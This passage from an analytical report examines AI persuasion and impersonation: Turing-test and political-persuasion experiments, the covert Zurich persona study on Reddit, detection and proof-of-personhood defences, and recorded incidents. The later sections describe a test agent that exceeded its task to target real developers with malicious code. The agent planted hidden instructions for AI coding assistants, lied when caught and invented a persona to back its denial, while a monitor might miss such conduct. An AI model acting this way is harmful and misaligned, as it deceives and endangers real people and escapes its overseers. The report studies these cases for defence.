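Interrogators found GPT-4.5 more convincing than real people, but only when it played a quiet young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. A campaign would also need personas such as pensioners, nurses and farmers, and the result doesn't show how convincingly the models would play them.

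Knowing a lot about AI or using chatbots often didn't make interrogators more accurate. The most accurate ones said something strange to see how the other party would react, or tried to override the machine's instructions, but few thought of this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

Students were slightly better than online workers at spotting the AI. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human over a fellow student 69% of the time, compared with 76% for online workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that shared knowledge, such as where people eat on campus, may have helped the students. A clerk shares much more of this kind of knowledge with a real colleague, so an AI posing as a colleague would probably be easier to detect than one posing as a stranger on social media.

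The games lasted a median of 4.2 minutes and eight messages, and Jones and Bergen say longer tests might better show how models would do in long-running deceptions. Suppose a persona has 20 regular acquaintances, each with a 0.1% chance per week of realising it is a machine. The chance that none realises within six months is 59%. At a weekly chance of 2%, that falls to about 1 in 37,000. Personas with these two detection rates could do equally well in a five-minute test.

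On the other hand, the interrogators knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it, whereas few people on social media are looking for one. The result is good evidence that a persona can get through brief exchanges with strangers, which is all that many campaigns need, but it is weak evidence about friendships lasting months.

### Changing political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers paid 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. They measured opinions on a 100-point scale and compared them with those of a control group, as in the later contest with debaters.

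Across versions of the experiment, the AI shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group. When the researchers combined the model, instructions and training that worked best, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These points measure how far opinions moved on a scale, not how many people changed sides, so someone who moved from 20 to 35 would still disagree.

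In one comparison, reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of about 7 points, compared with 10 for talking to it. Most of what personas do on social media is closer to posting such messages than to holding private conversations. Telling the AI about the participant added less than one point. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to their personalities.

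The number of factual claims mattered much more. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made about 22 checkable claims, compared with fewer than 6 on average. About 30% of the 22 were inaccurate, compared with 16% normally, or six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. They were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

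Inaccuracy would hurt a public campaign more than it hurt the AI in a private chat. In a public thread, anyone who knows the subject can correct a false claim in front of everyone else, and investigators can link accounts that repeat the same error.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. With replies chosen this way, a small open model that can run on a laptop was roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. AI companies therefore can't prevent this kind of persuasion just by controlling access to their best models.

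*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports four experiments on votes rather than opinions on policy. They covered the American presidential election of 2024, the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after talking for about six minutes with an AI that favoured her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Some shifts in the other experiments reached 10 points, according to Heise's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*.

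The AI in these experiments also relied on factual claims. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that it was less accurate when it supported right-wing positions, even when the researchers had told it to be truthful.

After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained, as did about a third of the effect on voters. In the later contest with debaters, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, which suggests that most of what lasts a month eventually fades too.

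Neither paper tested whether an AI with a false identity could do this. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. An AI posing as a neighbour might be more persuasive because people would trust it, or less persuasive because it couldn't recite 22 facts without seeming odd. In the Turing tests, interrogators who judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something were usually right. It is therefore hard for one persona to combine the character that best passed as human with the most persuasive arguments.

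### Multiplying the effect by reach and by decay

The researchers recruited and paid the people who talked to the AI, so the experiments don't show how many people would talk to it otherwise. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes, so they evidently didn't find it tedious. However, they had set aside the time for a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would have such long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

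An invented example shows how much depends on this. A region with one million voters is holding a referendum, and an AI's personas invite 200,000 of them into conversations. If 5% stay for nine minutes, the AI has a proper discussion with 10,000 people, or 1% of the voters. Suppose that opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that everyone above 50 votes yes. Raising a group's opinions by 9 points then changes the votes of 9% of its members from no to yes.

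| Size of the effect | When people vote | Points remaining | Voters who change sides | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points, as for policy opinions | The same day | 9.0 | 900 | 1,800 votes |
| 9 points, as for policy opinions | A month later | 3.6 | 360 | 720 votes |
| 3.9 points, as for Trump voters | The same day | 3.9 | 390 | 780 votes |
| 3.9 points, as for Trump voters | A month later | 1.3 | 130 | 260 votes |

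A margin as narrow as Trump's in Michigan in 2016 would be about 2,000 votes here, so even the largest effect falls just short of reversing it. Assuming an even spread of opinions also favors the AI, because far fewer voters are close to the middle in a presidential election.

The campaign is limited by the number of people willing to talk, not by money. If only 0.5% of those invited stayed, the margin would change by at most 180 votes. If each conversation required the model to read 10,000 tokens and write 2,000, all 10,000 conversations would cost about $400 at the prices assumed earlier.

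Public posts could win over more people despite being less persuasive. If 300,000 people saw a post and it shifted their support by only half a percentage point, 1,500 would change sides. That half point is a guess, and the study of the Internet Research Agency's posts suggests that the real figure may be close to zero.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit with nearly four million users, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit. This makes it one of the few tests of undisclosed personas on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

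The team described its results in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of reply. Replies based only on the text of the post earned a delta 17% of the time. Replies that also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had inferred from their earlier posts, earned one 18% of the time. Replies from a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas earned one 9% of the time. The rate for human comments was 3%.

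The gap between 17% and 18% could easily be due to chance, so personal information again seems to have added little. The model trained to write like successful members of the community did about half as well as the others. The team used a different mix of models for it, so the training may not be the cause, but the result is a hint that fitting in can make a persona less persuasive.

The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison between the three kinds of reply, because an AI judge picked each AI reply from 16 drafts, while many human comments are casual. The team partly addresses this by comparing the AI with experienced users who had earned at least 30 deltas. Replies that used personal information did better than 98% of these users.

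The team also dropped more than half of its 1,061 posts because somebody had deleted them, which left 478. If the three groups were about the same size, around 70 posts earned the AI a delta. Even if none of the deleted posts had earned one, the rate across all 1,061 would be between 6% and 7%, more than twice the human rate. Deltas are easy to earn, though, because users lose nothing by giving one, can give one after conceding only a small point, and come to this forum hoping for a good counterargument.

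Many replies also relied on invented personal details. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. In 43% the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a traumatic past. It appealed to personal experience in 65% but claimed formal credentials in only 4%. An AI model labelled the comments, and people checked samples of the labels. The released comments don't show which kind of reply each one was, so nobody outside the team can tell how much of the success came from arguments and how much from false testimony.

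The research team reported that users never raised concerns that an AI might be writing the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because users who did may have kept quiet to avoid breaking the forum's rules. When the moderators announced the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to reassure users that discussing the fake accounts in that thread wouldn't break those rules. Some users also asked how the research team knew that the people awarding deltas weren't bots themselves.

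Reddit's spam filters appear to have detected the personas better than its users did. The filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. If all 34 had run for four months, the detection rate would be about 21% a month, ten times the 2% assumed in the example of personas that share traces. At 21%, fewer than a quarter of personas would last six months, even if no shared traces linked them. These accounts may have been unusually easy to catch, since the team was studying persuasion rather than concealment. They still posted more than 1,500 comments, so partial detection did not stop the campaign.

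### Why the team withdrew its results

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The moderators objected mainly that the team had manipulated people without their consent. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators also said that the team had switched from the arguments its ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without asking the committee again.

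Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, research director at a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, argued that the experiment had harmed the forum itself. People who can't trust that they are talking to other people may stop debating there. This would harm even users who never saw one of the AI's comments.

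The team apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study, saying that the subject was important to society, that disclosure would have made the test impossible, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. The university at first agreed that the findings were too important to suppress, although it gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

Reddit's chief lawyer then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). It also said that its ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding.

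The 17% and 18% therefore come from a short summary that has not been peer-reviewed, and deserve less weight than the published experiments. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, which deceives nobody. Such a test can show whether a model's arguments are good, but not whether undisclosed accounts would survive in the forum or whether real users would reward them.

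### Appearing to be many

The Zurich team's accounts hardly ever worked together. The 1,532 released comments were spread across 1,515 discussions, so nearly every discussion had only one of them. In the political experiments, too, one AI talked to one person. These studies are good evidence about persuasion by a single persona, but they can't show what happens when a dozen personas agree with one another.

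Schroeder and colleagues suggest that such personas needn't imitate influential people. Political mobilisation often begins among ordinary accounts at the edges of a network, and a swarm could start there. It could also "like" posts by real people who already hold the view it is meant to spread, which requires no writing.

The number of personas needed for a false majority depends on the size of the discussion. Suppose that 40 real people comment on a town's plan to close a road, and 14 of them support it. If an operator adds 13 personas who also support it, supporters become a narrow majority, 27 out of 53. At the earlier estimate of $1.50 per persona per month, the 13 personas would cost about $20 for a month. In a national discussion with 40,000 real comments and the same split, the operator would need about 12,000 personas who each commented once. False majorities are therefore cheapest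 in small discussions, where officials may also have few other ways to find out what residents think.

Personas can look like a majority without persuading anyone. A resident who sees 27 supporters might change their mind, keep quiet, or get annoyed and write to the council. An experiment could separate these reactions without deceiving a real community. Researchers could recruit people to use a mock forum, tell them that some accounts might be artificial, and randomly vary how many personas supported each proposal. They would then ask participants for their own opinion and their estimate of what others think. If only the estimates changed, the main danger would be that personas mislead officials who use online discussion to judge public opinion.

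Schroeder and colleagues recommend simulation instead, and think it may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave. Researchers would put AI agents into an artificial social network that copies a real platform's connections, posting habits and recommendation system, then see which detectors catch them. This is a sensible way to test detectors, because the traces agents leave don't depend on whether anyone believes the agents. But if the simulated citizens are also AI models, the results would be a poor estimate of persuasion, since the models may be much easier or harder to sway than people are.

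### Finding AI-run accounts

A platform can look for AI-run accounts by examining how they write. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the Zurich comments had a recognisable style. The comments disagreed with the poster in 93% of cases and cited outside sources in 75%, while earlier studies of the same forum found that most human comments make no claim to authority. But style alone wouldn't prove that an AI wrote a comment, because some people argue that way too and the human comments used for comparison came from other discussions.

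Wrongly flagging real users is a serious problem because they vastly outnumber fakes. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 are AI personas. A classifier that catches 90% of the personas and wrongly flags 1% of real users would flag 90,000 personas and 999,000 people. Only about one flagged account in 12 would be fake. For at least half of the flagged accounts to be fake, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one real user in 1,100.

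The people it wrongly flagged would also have something in common, perhaps that they write in a second language, use AI to polish their posts, or are unusually formal. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot can be used to discredit real people.

They favour looking for coordination between accounts instead, which avoids having to judge whether their posts are true. This approach also has false positives, because real supporters of a cause post at the same time, share the same links and repeat the same slogans. An operator could train personas to imitate a genuine campaign, and genuine campaigners may openly use AI to translate or draft their messages.

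Coordination analysis still has the practical advantage of producing fewer cases. Suppose a platform sees 2,000 genuine campaigns and 20 fake ones in a month, and its detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 18 fakes and 100 genuine campaigns, so most of its alarms would be false. But a team could investigate all 118 cases by hand, which nobody could do for a million accounts.

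Platforms may not try very hard to stop fake accounts, since these add to the activity that brings in advertising revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose that regulators require continuous monitoring and outside audits, though they acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers to punish platforms it dislikes. They also propose labels that users could switch on to see which posts probably came from a swarm. If the labels relied on users' reports, an operator might have its personas report real people, so the labels would need protection from false reports made in large numbers.

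### Proof of personhood

A platform could ask users to prove that they are real, rather than looking for fakes itself. Proof of personhood lets someone show that they are a distinct human being, ideally without revealing which one. A trusted organisation would check the person once and issue a digital credential. The person could use it to open one account on each platform, and the platform would learn only that the credential was genuine and that nobody had used it there before.

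Requiring a different person's credential for each account would make mass impersonation much more expensive. Verifying 10,000 accounts by telephone costs about $2,600 in the United States, while renting 10,000 people's credentials at, say, $20 each would cost $200,000. The operator would also have 10,000 accomplices who knew they had broken the rules. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of telling the platform, at least one almost certainly would. Persona campaigns would then face a reporting risk similar to the one that limits attacks on insiders.

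Schroeder and colleagues think stronger proof of identity is among the most promising defences, but they list several objections. Millions of internet users have no official identification. Checking faces or irises instead creates a store of data that someone could steal or misuse, and people can't change their faces as they can a password. Thieves can also take over verified accounts. Rules that require real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who need anonymity to speak safely.

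Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people post anonymously once they have proved they are real, rechecking them from time to time, and charging a small subscription. A fee of $1 a month would add $10,000 to the $15,000 that the 10,000 personas cost to run. A government could easily pay that, but accounts that share a source of money are easier to link.

Anonymous credentials protect privacy only if the organisation that issues them can't connect them to what people later write. A dissident would have to trust that it can't, even though the issuer may be the government. The risk is smaller if people need credentials only to take part in particular decisions. A regulator that accepted one comment per credential would have stopped the student who apparently sent 7.7 million comments on net neutrality, without requiring anyone to have a credential to talk to friends online.

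A credential shows that a person opened the account, but not that the same person writes the posts. Someone could verify an account honestly and then let an AI run it, for money or out of conviction. Credentials would therefore keep one person from posing as thousands, but the same AI could still run the accounts of thousands of willing people.

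## AI systems observed acting on real people

In the experiments, researchers chose whom an AI would talk to and what it would try to get them to do. In July 2026, however, an AI agent working on a technical puzzle chose its own human targets, invented people to pressure them, and continued for 34 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running the agent but had not asked it to do this, and learned of it through a security alert.

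### The AISI incident

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which AISI told AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range, a simulated company network. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools and works through many steps without supervision. The runs involved seven models and two ranges. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

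| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 19 actions clustered into a few connected efforts, chiefly one by a single Mythos 5 agent. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that AISI has not shown that it tested the two under matching conditions. One agent also publicly offered to cooperate with others on the same challenge and left behind accounts that later agents found and used. Because the runs affected one another, nine runs of Mythos 5 are weaker evidence than nine independent cases would be.

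In the most serious run, the agent mistakenly linked two software developers to the exercise. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words connected with the exercise and found a project whose name matched. That project led it to a second developer, whose email domain happened to match a record on the test network. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI. The agent planned to hide malicious code in software that one of them maintained, expecting a machine inside the exercise to install it.

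The AI researched both developers and submitted the code under an invented name. It sent them five file transfers under false identities, two carrying malicious code and three meant to persuade a person to accept the change. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's page. Posing as a second invented person, an engineer in Germany who used the software, it then declared the code safe.

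The agent used the insider strategy, supported by mass impersonation on a very small scale, much as in the XZ Utils attack. All contact was remote, and there is no sign that the agent spent any money. But the plan again relied on malware to do the harm, so an informational-only AI could have run the personas and written the messages but not carried out the plan.

### A student, a maintainer and an alert

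Reuters (2026) identified the outsider who first raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to. He noticed the malicious code in a network scanning program called myNetwork and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent denied the accusation and altered its submission to remove the evidence, and the second persona backed it up.

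Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude to check his reading of it, and that both checks confirmed the code was malicious. The maintainer then rejected the change on security grounds.

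One agent, using two accounts, nearly got Demir to withdraw a correct warning. If he had, the maintainer would have seen a proposed improvement, an endorsement from an apparent user and no objections. The persuasion experiments didn't include a case in which an AI uses a false witness against someone who has caught it lying.

The agent was not trying to persuade Demir. The model of insider approaches in an earlier section includes only reports by the target, but any reader of a public page can report what they see. Outside readers could not see the file transfers to the two developers. An AI that wrote privately to a payments clerk would face only the clerk's suspicion and the company's checks.

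AISI's monitoring worked separately from the people on GitHub. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the misbehaviour began, its security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. Staff reviewed the agent's activity, found the malicious submission, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general traffic monitoring, and no system was checking the agents' messages to people in real time. That kind of monitoring would have much less to detect if an AI sent only ordinary messages.

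AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances. In at least one small breach, the agent briefly had access to Demir's isolated environment while he was testing some of its code, according to a diagram from the technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. Had he opened the code on his ordinary computer, checking it would have made him the victim.

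The failure is weak evidence about how often such a campaign would succeed, since even a method that works half the time has an even chance of failing on its first attempt. This attempt also had an obvious handicap because both accounts were strangers with no history. Jia Tan, by contrast, had spent more than a year doing useful work for XZ Utils before anyone gave him control.

### How much the test conditions explain

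To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block help with hacking. The public can't get either model in that form. No agent broke out of its test environment, because AISI had already allowed internet access.

The instructions also contributed. In some runs, AISI accidentally gave agents the instructions for the other range, which made the task look impossible without going outside its intended limits. But some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. AISI had not told any of the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that models trained to behave well didn't need to be told.

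Willison is not at all surprised that agents set up this way attacked real targets. After reading the instructions that AISI published, Schneier concludes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. He compares the models to a genie who grants a wish to the letter.

These objections explain why the agent was on the internet and looking for a way around the puzzle better than they explain why it lied. Even if it had reached the wrong project by accident, it could have stopped when a stranger pointed out that its code was malicious. Instead, it denied the charge and invented a person to support its denial. It is also unclear whether the missing filters would have affected this part of the campaign, because a filter that looks for hacking may not react to an agent that invents a person and argues with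 someone.

Companies also give agents difficult tasks, internet access and incomplete instructions. AISI says there is no clear indication that agents behave similarly outside tests, and that it can't yet say how likely they are to do so.

### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

In August, AISI called the evidence on this point mixed. The agent's recorded reasoning included "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But the agent seems to have concluded that the two developers were characters in the exercise.

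AISI researchers later replayed the incident to see what that belief was based on (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). When an agent's record of its work grows too long for the model to take in, the model replaces it with a summary and continues from that. In this case Mythos 5's summary called real people "personas", so each later step started from the earlier mistake. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code, replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it whether an attack would do harm.

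After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with all 16 additions in place, it still continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 trials and went ahead in the other three.

Järviniemi and colleagues then examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of answers it pointed to a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, but using one is just as common among real programmers. In about a third it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and every one favoured the conclusion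 that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks produced it, but they lacked the information about the model's training needed to confirm this or rule it out.

When Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

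Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could try to slip malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried, and the main reason for not trying that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
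| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked difficult, and it might behave differently if the attack were easy. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but this may be partly because they recognised the test. They suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure may instead overstate its willingness to attack real people. In 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked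 people it correctly took to be imaginary.

The blackmail simulations did not show whether a model would treat a real person the same way. In July 2026, a model attacked real people while claiming they were fictional. A model's claim that its surroundings are simulated is therefore a poor reason to dismiss its behavior in them.

What the model believed makes no difference to the person it targets, but it matters to whoever is monitoring the model. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But after a separate incident, when Mythos 5 attacked a real target during one of Anthropic's own evaluations, the company concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A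 monitor that checks whom an agent is writing to, and under what name, would not depend on the agent's own explanation of its actions.

Most of this analysis comes from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model. When they published their findings on 23 October 2026, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for METR's own review.

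### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An earlier case, in February 2026, involved almost entirely words and no malware. An AI agent working under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project wanted a human who understood each contribution and had set aside that task for newcomers.

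The agent, or someone using its accounts, then looked through his past contributions and published a blog post that named him and accused him of hypocrisy and of keeping AI out to protect his own standing. An apology followed, and matplotlib did not accept the change.

The agent was pressuring a high-leverage insider, since Shambaugh helps decide what goes into widely used software. The pressure failed with him but had some effect on others. He estimated that roughly a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. Future employers or their AI tools may also come across the post without the explanation.

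It is unclear how much of this the AI did by itself. The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that they had set it up as an experiment, supervised it very little and not told it to attack anyone. Outsiders can't check this account, and the operator had an obvious motive to blame the software. The operator had also given the agent a combative personality. A person could have requested the post, or written it. Without complete logs like the ones AISI had, the case is good evidence that an AI agent's accounts can be used this way, but much weaker evidence that an agent would choose to do so.

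### Persona networks run by people with AI

Where AI-written personas have appeared in larger numbers, a person has usually been in charge. The companies that make the models have direct evidence of some of these operations, because they have records of what the operators asked their models to do.

In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operator who had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several political clients. Claude wrote comments for the personas and decided whether each one should like, share, answer or ignore a given post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, or at least a couple of hundred each on average. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seemed more interested in maintaining long relationships than in reaching a large audience.

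OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with progress reports to edit. The reports mentioned hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Staff write such reports to impress their superiors, so the numbers may be inflated. OpenAI found posts online that matched the reports' descriptions, but most had attracted little attention.

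Google said in February 2026 that influence operators were using its Gemini models to work faster, for instance in research and translation, but that it had found no breakthrough in what they could do. Google can also see how such operations perform on its own platforms, though its most striking engagement figures predate the wide use of AI text. In 2022 it removed more than 50,000 channels, blogs and accounts belonging to Dragonbridge, a pro-Chinese network, and 58% of the YouTube channels had no subscribers.

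Low engagement is the common finding, and it fits the study of the Internet Research Agency's posts. But likes and views are the wrong measure for campaigns that don't depend on public engagement, such as sending fake comments to a ministry or using a persona to befriend one official.

These operations came to light in a way the section on models predicted. Anthropic could see all of its operator's personas together because a single customer was running them, even if they looked different on Facebook or X. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computers leaves no such record with any company, so the threat reports are skewed towards operators who were careless or didn't mind using an American company's product.

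### Cases that pass for human ones

Demir thought he had caught a hacker. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. He learned it was an AI agent only because AISI contacted him. If the agent had belonged to someone who kept quiet, GitHub might have closed the accounts, and people would have assumed a human was responsible, as they do with many attempted frauds.

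The record is missing the undetected deceptions discussed in the section on statistics, and also some failed attempts, because nobody knew an AI was responsible for them. The observed cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often AIs make such attempts or how often they succeed. They come disproportionately from laboratories, which keep every message their agents send, and from agents that worked in public.

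Laboratories can at least search their records. AISI has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that it had missed. A company that runs agents could do the same if it kept such transcripts. The people who receive the messages can't, because each has only one side of one conversation.

### Influence without a plan

AI systems have also changed people's behavior when apparently no person or machine intended it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's conversational model, LaMDA, for discriminatory language. After many conversations with it, he became convinced that it was sentient. He raised this inside the company, invited a lawyer to talk to LaMDA about representing it, and took his case to The Washington Post. Google said that the evidence did not support his claim, put him on leave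 and later dismissed him.

Lemoine was an insider who broke his employer's rules and faced serious personal consequences. None of the experiments has shown a participant doing this. LaMDA was far weaker than current models, and there is no evidence that it was pursuing any goal. His case supports the concern of Dassanayake and colleagues that some employees might help an AI because they believe it deserves moral consideration. However, he was only one of the people at Google who talked to LaMDA, and he went to the press, where Google could respond. Someone with the same beliefs who quietly copied the model would have been much harder to stop.

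Users showed a similar attachment on a much larger scale when they campaigned to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some describing GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. That spring, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned the campaign. Some users asked it to help write their appeals, but it would have helped with an appeal for almost anything else.

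The protesters were real people acting openly under their own names or usual pseudonyms, so a search for fake accounts would have found nothing wrong. The forum post about building a movement described a similar scenario, in which an AI gains defenders by being useful and pleasant to a great many people. The protesters had only limited power, however. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests. By the company's count, about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day at that time. With ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, that was several hundred thousand people.
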